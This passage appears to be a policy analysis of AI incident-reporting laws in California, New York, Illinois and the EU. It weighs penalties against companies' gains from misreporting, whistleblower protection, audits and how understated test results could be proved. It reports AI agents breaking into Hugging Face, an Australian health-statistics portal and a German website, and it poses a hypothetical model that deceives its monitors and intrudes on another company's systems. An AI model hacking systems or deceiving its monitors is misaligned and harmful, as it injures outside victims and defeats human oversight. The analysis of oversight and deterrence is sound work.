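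OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical report and the independent report it had commissioned.

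Both accounts could be partly true. A company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents a subpoena demands. A demand for every detail of 80 incidents could also take any company more than a few weeks to answer. The court could compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI produced. As of the latest reports in November, no court had ruled on the alleged obstruction or any other part of the case.

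The direct penalty for resisting a California subpoena is weak. There is no automatic fine, so the Attorney General must first ask a court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the ordinary fine for contempt is at most $1,000 per act. A judge can jail a person who refuses to do something within their power, but not a company. Press accounts do not mention a court order compelling OpenAI to comply with a subpoena before the lawsuit.

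The lawsuit gives the state better tools, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can sanction a party that refuses. In serious cases, the judge can treat disputed facts as proved against a party that hid the evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might learn much less if the parties settled before trial.

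Alabama issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an industry-wide inquiry. Prosecutors could charge a company that knowingly lied in its answers to the agency under section 1001, the general federal law against false statements. Bonta was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

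### The late warning to Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal holding statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. California cites the breach in its lawsuit, and Bonta's office says the databases the agents entered included some with sensitive health information.

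No law clearly penalized the delay in telling Australia. There is no sign that the breach injured anyone, so it was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless the agent had deceived OpenAI. Even if it was, OpenAI could have met its duty by reporting only to California. The New York and Illinois laws have the same limit, and neither was in force.

The EU AI Act does not require a provider to warn a foreign government whose computers its model has entered. Access to non-public data might not count as a serious incident unless it caused serious harm or breached EU law protecting fundamental rights. It is also unclear how far the duty to report such incidents covers experimental models that a company has not placed on the European market.

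Australian privacy law requires an organization to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. The Australian government held this information, so the duty would normally fall on the hacked government body rather than on the company responsible for the agent. That body could not notify anyone until it knew about the breach. If the portal contained only totals that did not identify individuals, the duty would not have arisen. Computer crime laws can punish unauthorized access, but usually only if someone intended it, and they do not set a deadline for telling the victim.

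California's Unfair Competition Law may be the closest thing to a penalty. A prosecutor could argue that a company acts unfairly if it knows its agent has entered someone's computer and waits weeks to say so. According to press accounts, the state uses the Australian case to illustrate unauthorized access and the seriousness of the other incidents, rather than to make a separate claim about the delay.

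Reuters reported that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On September 16, six days after telling Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favor transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain. The promise was voluntary and carried no penalty of its own, but if OpenAI broke it while advertising its openness, a state could argue that the company had misled the public. SB 53 would also apply if OpenAI put the promise in its safety framework.

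### The Commission's first information requests

The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information to model providers in August 2026, the month it gained the power to fine them. No fine appears to have followed by early December, which is not surprising given the steps that must come before one. The Commission also need not publish its fines on model providers, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that every provider answered fully.

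The requests still expose providers to a larger penalty than California's subpoenas do. If a company answered a request with blog posts and heavily redacted documents, the Commission could seek a penalty of up to 3 percent of turnover for a negligently incomplete answer, without proving that the underlying incident was reportable.

The Commission may have more difficulty with incidents from before August. Mission Local mentions a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The AI Act would have required OpenAI to report it only if it was a serious incident, which could depend on how much the hijacking harmed the website's owner. If it was serious, the chance of a fine would depend largely on whether the report was still missing on August 2. Either way, the Commission can ask about the incident, and a false answer now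 would be a new infringement.

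## How do the maximum penalties compare with what a company could gain?

The largest developers take in enough revenue within minutes to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation. The EU's maximum is much higher. It is about $12 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, but only about $138 million for Anthropic, because Anthropic had far less revenue last year. Whether a penalty deters a company depends on how much the company could gain by misreporting and how likely an authority is to punish it. A $1 million penalty can deter a company of any size if misreporting would save it only $50,000.

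### Becker's model

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), an economist's essay that treats offenders as people who weigh the gains from an offense against its likely costs. Applied to a company, the simplest version has three quantities:

- G is the gain, meaning how much better off the company is if it misreports than if it reports honestly and on time.
- p is the probability that an authority discovers the misreporting, proves it and penalizes the company.
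- F is the penalty the company then pays, which is often below the legal maximum.

A company that misreports gains G if it escapes punishment and G − F if it has to pay a penalty of F. If the probability of punishment is p, its expected gain is (1 − p) × G + p × (G − F), which simplifies to G − p × F. Misreporting is therefore profitable on average if G is greater than p × F, the expected penalty. To deter a company, the penalty has to be larger than G ÷ p. If Larkfield could gain $5 million by misreporting and had a one in ten chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million.

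This version assumes that the company cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Becker's own model also allows for people who dislike or enjoy risk. Managers who dread even a small chance of a huge fine would misreport less often than the simple formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that the company knows p and F. Nobody knows them yet for AI notifications, because no authority is known to have penalized anyone. The probability will depend partly on whistleblowers and access to test records.

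Another assumption is that the company decides as one person would. In practice, a manager whose bonus depends on a launch may gain from a false report while the shareholders pay the fine.

Under the formula, the company also keeps its gain after it pays the penalty. If a court took the gain away, misreporting would be profitable only if (1 − p) × G were greater than p × F. California has used its older consumer law to seek OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a civil penalty.

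Finally, the formula leaves out delay. To a company that can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $600 million fine due in five years costs about $373 million today.

Governments can raise the expected penalty by increasing either the probability of punishment (p) or the fine (F). Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because fighting crime is costly, Becker looked for the levels of punishment and probability that minimize society's total loss. Raising the probability requires investigators and technical experts, while raising a maximum fine costs the state very little. The model therefore implies high penalties for offenses that are hard to detect. California instead cut SB 53's maximum penalty during drafting, even though a false summary of internal tests is very hard to detect. Reasons outside the model for limiting penalties include the constitutional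 ban on excessive fines and the risk of ruining a company over an honest mistake.

### How much the companies earn

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its accounts, but Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, reported on leaked audited documents that he said the Financial Times had verified. Jacobs' *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that these documents show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. The figures for the two older companies, Alphabet and Meta, come from their own published results for 2025 (Alphabet and Meta, 2026).

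| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Source of the 2025 figure | Latest annualized revenue | Source of the annualized figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion | Leaked accounts, reportedly audited | $50 billion, end of November 2026 | Unnamed sources, unaudited |
| Anthropic | $4.585 billion | Stock-market filing | $81 billion, October 31, 2026 | Stock-market filing, unaudited measure |
| Alphabet | $402.8 billion | Company results release | Not used here | |
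| Meta | $201.0 billion | Company results release, unaudited | Not used here | |

Annualized revenue is a projection, not money already earned. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figure rose by $10 billion in October. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI calculates its figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

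Reports disagree about OpenAI's revenue. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annualized revenue in late September at nearly $70 billion, but the later article says it was roughly $50 billion both then and at the end of November. The lower figure fits better with the third-quarter revenue of $10 billion that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports, also citing an unnamed source. The same article notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so small differences between their figures mean little.

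### The maximums measured in revenue

A company with $65 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue. The next table shows how long each company takes to bring in revenue equal to each maximum penalty, using annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic and 2025 revenue for Alphabet and Meta.

| Maximum penalty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta |
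|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, willful failure to answer: $200,000 | 2.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| US federal law, false statement: $500,000 | 5.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 10.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation: $3 million | 31.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
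| EU, 3 percent of 2025 turnover | 2.9 days ($392 million) | 15 hours ($138 million) | 11 days ($12.1 billion) | 11 days ($6.0 billion) |

The federal maximums leave out the rule that allows a fine of twice the gain or loss. The state amounts are for single violations, and a court could count several violations. Alphabet's EU maximum could be lower if the Commission may count only the sales of the subsidiary that provides the model.

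Comparing penalties with revenue makes them look smaller than they are, since most revenue goes toward costs. Meta's maximum EU fine equals 11 days of its revenue but 26 days of its operating income. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge caused by the rise in the company's value. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which a $138 million fine would have increased by about 24%.

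Neither company would struggle to pay, however. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September.

### Why the EU maximum lags behind fast-growing companies

If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the preceding financial year would probably be 2025. The maximum fine would be 3 percent of $4.585 billion, which is less than 0.2 percent of the company's annualized revenue. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about 0.8 percent of annualized revenue.

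The lag hardly matters for companies that grow slowly. Alphabet's revenue grew by 15 percent in 2025 and Meta's by 22 percent. If they grew at the same rates in 2026, their maximum fines would still be about 2.6 and 2.5 percent of that year's revenue.

The Commission could reduce the problem by waiting, since it normally has five years to impose a fine. Anthropic earned about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If it earned revenue in the fourth quarter at October's annualized rate, its turnover for the year would be about $53 billion and its maximum fine about $1.6 billion. Once the company closed its 2026 accounts, the maximum could therefore be almost 12 times as high as in December. But the Commission cannot count on growth, since OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November.

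The same lag affects the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024. If California's law had applied in 2025, the penalty clause would not have covered Anthropic unless affiliates' revenue had lifted it over the threshold, even though the company's revenue that year was $4.6 billion.

### What a company could gain by misreporting

The largest gain could come from avoiding a delayed release. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and then stalled, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2, according to the Hindustan Times article. The value of releasing a model on time therefore depends heavily on the model.

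Suppose a new model would raise a company's annualized revenue by $10 billion, which is how much Anthropic's rose in October from all causes. A one-month delay would cost the company up to $830 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, about $375 million before other costs if computing and infrastructure consumed 55 percent of revenue, as they did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Some customers would also pay for an older model in the meantime, which would reduce the loss further. Even so, the loss could easily exceed Anthropic's present maximum EU fine.

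It is less certain that an honest report would delay a release. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release because of what a report contains. A delay is more likely if the company's own safety framework requires it to hold back a model with such test results. Admitting the results would then force the company to wait or break a promise that the state can penalize. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A company may therefore gain more by deceiving the Commission than by deceiving California, which offsets part of the difference between their penalties.

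A company could also gain by avoiding an investigation. It would otherwise have to spend money on lawyers and use staff time, and investigators may demand changes to the business. In its annual report for 2025, Alphabet says that legal and regulatory changes, including investigations and lawsuits, have led to fines and caused it to change its business practices.

An honest report could also give evidence to people who want to sue. Anthropic's 2025 results included a $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz*, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. The settlement is about 11 times the company's current maximum EU fine.

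A company has less bad publicity to avoid when its report is confidential, as California's incident reports and internal-use summaries are, because customers and journalists would not normally see an honest filing. Transparency reports, by contrast, are public. If Larkfield had to publish that its new model helped testers plan a biological attack, some customers might choose a rival's model, so Larkfield would have a commercial reason to leave the result out.

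A company has the most to gain from withholding bad news just before it sells shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and that seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. If bad news had lowered the price by 1 percent, the company would have received about $790 million less from the public sale alone. A $1 million penalty equals about a tenth of a cent per new share.

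Managers can also have large personal stakes. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A 1 percent fall would have cost him about $200 million on paper. None of this implies that Anthropic withheld anything. OpenAI could face the same incentive if it lists its shares in 2027 as planned. However, hiding serious bad news from investors can break securities law, which could cost a company far more than an AI reporting penalty.

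### A hypothetical example

Suppose Larkfield had a turnover of $20 billion in the preceding year and is considering hiding an alarming test result. The maximum EU fine is $600 million. If Larkfield has a 10 percent chance of receiving that fine, the expected penalty is $60 million. Hiding the result would then be profitable if Larkfield gained more than that from it.

At the same 10 percent chance, each violation of California's law has an expected penalty of at most $100,000, so matching the EU's expected penalty of $60 million would take 600 violations. In New York or Illinois, it would take 201 violations if a court applied the $3 million maximum to every violation after the first. A realistic case involves far fewer. For example, four violations in each of the three states could bring penalties of at most $24 million in total, before accounting for the 10 percent chance.

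The expected penalty is proportional to both the probability of punishment and the size of the fine. At the maximum fine, a 1 percent chance of punishment gives an expected penalty of $6 million in the EU and $10,000 for one California violation. A 50 percent chance gives $300 million and $500,000. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, a 10 percent chance of punishment would give an expected penalty of $6 million.

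The next table shows how likely punishment must be to make misreporting unprofitable for different sizes of gain, assuming that the authorities impose the maximum penalty.

| Larkfield's gain from misreporting | One violation in California: $1 million | Four violations in each of the three states: $24 million | Maximum EU fine: $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| $5 million | Cannot deter | 21% | 0.8% |
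| $50 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 8% |
| $400 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 67% |
| $1 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

"Cannot deter" means that misreporting would be profitable even if punishment were certain. Better detection could make the EU fine a sufficient deterrent for gains of up to $600 million, but the state penalties alone would still be insufficient for gains above $24 million.

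The US federal rule that allows a fine of twice the gain avoids this problem because the maximum grows with the gain. But even if prosecutors could prove the gain and the court imposed the maximum, misreporting would still be profitable on average whenever the chance of punishment was below 50 percent.

### Why a small penalty might still work

Reporting is cheap, so a company with little to hide would gain almost nothing by misreporting. The proposed federal reports would have taken each company 330 hours a year. At an assumed $300 an hour, that comes to about $100,000 a year, or $25,000 for each quarterly report. If Larkfield skipped one report just to save that money, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, or even a 3 percent chance, would outweigh the saving.

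Many filings will probably contain nothing alarming, so a modest penalty could ensure that governments receive most of them. It could also lead companies to hire staff and set up procedures for reporting. Once Larkfield had a team that routinely collected test results, someone would have to interfere with that work to hide a bad result, and the team might object. But governments most need reports about dangerous models and serious incidents, and the argument that reporting is cheap does not apply to those cases because a company may gain millions by hiding the facts.

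Companies also obey laws for reasons other than the expected penalty. Many employees would refuse to sign a false report simply because it was illegal, and a lawyer who helped file one could lose the right to practice. So even a legal duty with a small penalty gives cautious staff an argument they would not have if reporting were voluntary.

The model can also include reputation. If R is the extra reputational damage to a company when people learn that it misreported, and q is the probability that they learn of it, misreporting pays only if G is greater than p × F + q × R. The probability q can be higher than p because a journalist can expose a false report even if the state never proves a violation. If Larkfield had a 5 percent chance of being exposed and losing $500 million in business as a result, its expected loss would be $25 million. That is 250 times the expected penalty for one California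 violation at a 10 percent chance of punishment.

Losses on this scale are possible. Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, according to the Khaleej Times article. If 1 percent of them left, the company would lose at least $11.9 million in annual revenue. Mint reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. At that valuation, a 0.01 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $175 million.

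But reputation also gives a company a reason to hide bad news, and it is unclear how strongly customers react when they learn of it. Studies of other industries offer better evidence on this than a formula. OpenAI's revenue for July to September 2026 was nearly 50 percent higher than in the previous quarter, even though the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack in July. Its sales might have grown faster without the attack, and customers might react more strongly to a proven lie than to an accident that the company admitted.

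## How would a false or missing report be discovered and proved?

Most misreporting would be discovered only if an employee told an official or an investigator obtained the company's test records. The European Commission can demand those records and test a model, but the new state laws don't give the offices that receive the reports either power. Even with the evidence, a false test result will be much harder to prove than a missed deadline, because honest experts can disagree about what a model can do.

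### Who would notice

| Misreporting | Who is most likely to notice | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading test result | Employees who ran the test | What the company told the authority |
| Risk assessment left out of a summary | Employees who carried it out | That the summary omits it |
| Late incident report | Employees who handled the incident | When the company filed the report |
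| Unreported incident with an outside victim | The victim | Whose model was responsible |
| Unreported incident inside the company | Employees | Whether the law required a report |
| Large training run not notified to the EU | A cloud provider | The total computing power used |
| Missing disclosure statement | Anyone who reads the published list | Whether the company had to file |

Employees appear most often as the source of discovery, but few can see the whole problem, because the engineers who run a test may never read the report about it.

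Victims, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, notice the harm but not that a report is missing. A victim can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave a victim's report unread.

A cloud provider that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it could estimate whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold. It would rarely see safety test results. Neither the EU AI Act nor the three state laws require it to report a customer's training run, and its contract with the customer may forbid it from doing so. If a developer trains a model in its own data centers, no cloud provider has this usage data.

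Rival companies can test a released model and compare the results with the developer's transparency report. They cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally, and a released model's safety filters may hide abilities that the developer measured with the filters off. In Europe, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission. A scientific panel of independent experts can also formally alert the AI Office to a model's systemic risks.

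### What protection do whistleblowers have in California?

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not punish them for disclosing a violation of the law's reporting rules or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, so the law protects them even if they turn out to be mistaken.

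A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. She has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. They must also share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused of wrongdoing. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with supporting internal reporting and requiring companies to remind employees of their rights. The channel could also produce evidence. If Larkfield's directors read in March that a test result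 was wrong and the company repeated the result in April, the company would struggle to claim good faith.

The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. An employee who called that office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. That law protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation, including an accountant or a salesperson, but it is less useful for someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

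Contractors have weaker protection than employees, although developers often hire outside specialists to test models. The original version of SB 53 covered contractors, but late amendments removed that coverage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also gives no specific protection to an employee who goes to a journalist, and it offers no reward to compensate for a damaged career. An engineer with valuable company shares could lose a lot of money by exposing a false report, even if the company never fired her.

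### What protection do they have elsewhere?

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law applies to employers generally. It protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific public danger. They must usually try to tell the employer before contacting the state. A freelance tester may therefore have better protection in New York than in California, despite California's special AI provisions.

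Illinois largely copied California's clause but also protects reports to its emergency management agency. However, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the Illinois Act rules out private lawsuits, whereas California's expressly lets covered employees sue over retaliation. An Illinois employee would probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law preserves. Connecticut also modeled its protections on California's, and its ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026.

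The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report AI Act violations, including contractors and former employees. National laws implement it, so an engineer whom Larkfield dismissed in San Francisco might struggle to use it. She could still send information to the AI Office, which opened a confidential online channel in November 2025.

### What the Illinois audits could find

The annual audits begin in 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. A good auditor could compare Larkfield's transparency report with the test records behind it, which no state official can do without further legal steps.

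The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to one section, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as checking compliance with "the Act's requirements", but incident reports are in another section. An auditor might still find an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed the incident procedures in its own framework.

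The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid criticizing the developer. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. A shortage could make good auditors harder to replace and so more willing to criticize, but it could also leave developers with weak auditors.

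Developers can make auditors work on their premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The auditor reports on "substantial" compliance and material deviations, so the audit report might not mention an isolated misleading sentence. Illinois then receives a redacted copy. The report must describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, so officials could at least tell whether the auditor had examined original test records or only the company's summaries.

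### What can the authorities inspect?

| Authority | Staff and money | Power to obtain test records | Power to test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 sets no staffing level and provides no funds | None in SB 53 | None |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Large frontier developers pay its costs | None in the RAISE Act, but it can make rules | None |
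| Illinois emergency management agency | Large frontier developers pay its costs | Can obtain the redacted audit report | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Binding requests from the Commission | Yes, including through outside experts |

California's office can read a summary and ask questions, but SB 53 does not oblige Larkfield to answer them. If officials suspect a report is false, they need the Attorney General to issue a subpoena, so they have to form that suspicion without seeing the evidence that would justify it. The office must also limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need for them, which protects secrets but leaves fewer people to spot inconsistencies.

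New York's office will probably have steadier funding than California's because developers pay for it, and it could use its rulemaking power to ask for a fuller account of an incident than California's short statement. The department can examine banks and insurers, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not extend that power to AI developers. Like California's office, New York's would need the state's Attorney General, who has separate subpoena powers. The Act tells the office to consider sending her reports "as appropriate" but does not require it to send them.

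The EU's AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without suspecting a violation. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission can draw experts from the scientific panel, but it must check their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert who is not independent.

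These powers have limits. The articles on general-purpose models do not let officials search a company's offices, as the Commission can in competition cases. A new evaluation also measures what the model does now, not what the company's test showed six months earlier. To prove a false report, the Commission would also want the older version of the model and the original records. If Larkfield said the records no longer existed, the evaluation could prove the model was dangerous without proving the company had known.

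### Proving that a company understated a result

Suppose Larkfield gives its new model 40 hacking tasks. The model solves 12 (30 percent) in the standard test. Another team gives the model better tools and several attempts at each task, and it solves 22 (55 percent). Larkfield's framework requires stronger safeguards above 50 percent. The company mentions only the 30 percent result in its transparency report and its summaries to the states, and gives the same figure when the Commission asks for its results.

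An investigator would first compare the exact wording with the records. "Our highest result was 30 percent" is false. "The model solved 30 percent of tasks in our standard test" is true but probably misleading, because a reader would not expect a much higher result to exist. Either statement could break the state and EU rules. American prosecutors would find the second harder to prosecute, and they would have no case unless Larkfield had sent the result to a federal agency.

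| Rule | What must be wrong | Must it be material? | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on false statements | A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes, but the laws do not define the word | A reasonable statement in good faith is exempt |
| State penalties for noncompliant documents | A document without required content | Not expressly | No requirement in the text |
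| EU Article 101 | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Not expressly | Intent or negligence |
| US section 1001 | A false statement or concealment | Yes | Knowing and willful |

Materiality should be easy to prove here, because the omitted result crossed the company's own threshold for safeguards. Materiality would be doubtful if the two results had been 30 and 33 percent. Under the EU rule, a trivial error could still be an infringement, but any fine should be small.

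Proving Larkfield's state of mind would depend on who knew about the second test. An email from a manager asking to leave out the 55 percent result would probably be enough under every rule. If the second team had never told the people who wrote the report about the test, a federal prosecution would probably fail. In California, Larkfield would have to argue that its ignorance was reasonable, which would be difficult if nobody had asked the other teams for results. In Europe, the Commission could call the same failure negligent, particularly if Larkfield had skipped the legal review and accuracy checks that Wilson Sonsini advises providers to prepare.

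The standard of proof also differs. To convict, a federal jury must have no reasonable doubt, while in an American civil case the state normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not. EU courts require the Commission to produce precise and consistent evidence, and they give the company the benefit of any doubt.

### How uncertain results and redactions help the defense

With only 40 tasks, a result of 55 percent is compatible with a true success rate between about 40 and 70 percent, using the usual 95 percent interval. Larkfield could therefore argue that it had not established that the model's true rate was above 50 percent. If the model had solved 220 of 400 tasks, the interval would run from about 50 to 60 percent and the argument would be much weaker.

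Larkfield could also dispute which test was right. It might argue that the better tools included hints no attacker would have, or that some answers had been in the training data. Experts could support either side, and a court might hesitate to call one honest interpretation false. But uncertainty about the model's ability is a poor excuse for hiding a result, because Larkfield could have reported both figures and explained why it trusted the lower one.

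Larkfield's best argument under the state laws may be that it did not have to report the second test. The transparency report must summarize assessments of catastrophic risk that the company conducted under its framework, and Larkfield could say that the second team was doing exploratory research. The state would then need evidence that the company used the result as a risk assessment, for example by discussing it before the release. The argument would not excuse a false statement that 30 percent was the highest result.

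Larkfield could also redact a hacking result from its published report on the ground that publishing it would help attackers, and outsiders could not then check the result. Larkfield would have to keep the unredacted report, but SB 53 does not expressly require it to keep the raw test logs, which an investigator would need even more.

The right to redact applies to documents the developer publishes. It does not expressly cover the confidential summaries sent to the state, so trade secrecy would be a weak excuse for leaving the 55 percent result out of them. But a summary need not contain every detail, so a developer can omit a lot by keeping it short.

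### Why heavier penalties can reduce reporting

A company that discovers its own violation can report it or stay silent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell modeled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the simplest version of their model, a violator confesses if the penalty for confessing is no higher than the expected penalty for silence.

Suppose a violation carries a $10 million fine and the authority has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. A company that stays silent will pay $2 million on average, so it will confess if doing so reduces the fine to $2 million or slightly less, but not if it must still pay the full $10 million. This discount need not weaken deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the law expects to lose about $2 million either way. The authority also saves the cost of investigating companies that confess.

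Doubling the fine to $20 million without offering a discount makes confessing less attractive. The company would now pay $20 million if it confessed and $4 million on average if it kept quiet, so keeping quiet would save it $16 million, up from $8 million. It would also have more reason to spend money on concealment, which could reduce the chance of discovery.

The same problem arises when an incident report reveals another offense. Suppose Larkfield's model deceives its monitors and breaks into another company's systems, and an accurate report would show that Larkfield had switched off a safeguard promised in its framework. Penalties and damages for that failure would total $10 million. California could add up to $1 million if Larkfield did not report the incident. At a 20 percent chance of discovery, not reporting would cost Larkfield an average of $2.2 million, while reporting would cost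 $10 million.

In this example, California could make reporting cheaper than silence by raising the penalty for silence above $40 million, cutting the cost of the underlying failure below $2.2 million for companies that report it, or raising the chance of discovery above 91 percent. The size of a penalty therefore matters less than what it punishes, because a heavier penalty for silence encourages reporting, while a heavier penalty for the safeguard failure discourages it unless companies that report pay less.

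The example assumes the report would expose everything, but Larkfield could meet California's requirement with a short description that did not mention the safeguard, and the state's public records exemption might keep the report from the victim's lawyers. Both make reporting less risky for the company but leave the state and the public with less information.

A company that has already missed a deadline faces a similar choice between filing late and staying silent. If California would impose the full $1 million penalty for a late report and has a 10 percent chance of discovering a missing one, staying silent costs only $100,000 on average. The company will file late only if it expects a court to treat a voluntary filing far more leniently.

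Heavy penalties can also discourage testing. The state laws require summaries of "any assessment" of internal risks, so a company that conducts fewer assessments has less to report and less to get wrong. The company must follow the procedures in its published framework, which limits how much testing it can avoid, but it could still choose easier tests or stop once it had a favorable result.

### Do any of these laws reward prompt disclosure?

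None of the five laws guarantees a company a smaller penalty or immunity for reporting promptly. The state penalties depend on severity, so a judge could still treat an early confession leniently. The laws allow officials to send incident reports to other government bodies, and they do not forbid prosecutors from using a report as evidence of another violation. A company also cannot refuse to report by invoking the right against self-incrimination, which in the United States belongs only to individuals.

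The European Commission could also impose a smaller fine on a company that came forward early, but its procedural rules contain no leniency program like the one for cartels, which can spare the first member to confess from any fine. The AI Act also lacks the protection in the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, under which notifying an incident must not in itself increase a company's liability. Companies have a limited right to silence in Europe. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand documents and facts but cannot force a company to admit a violation.

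The US Department of Justice rewards companies that voluntarily disclose crimes, but its policy generally excludes disclosures they already had to make. An answer to a mandatory survey would therefore probably not have qualified.

OpenAI's dispute with California illustrates the risk of partial disclosure. OpenAI had reported the losses of control that the state cites, and Attorney General Bonta then described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Another developer might conclude that it should volunteer less. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency had left the true extent of its violations unknown, the Associated Press reported. A fuller account might therefore have brought the company better treatment, though California's law gives developers no way to know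 in advance whether it would.

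## Have penalties for misreporting worked on large companies in other industries?

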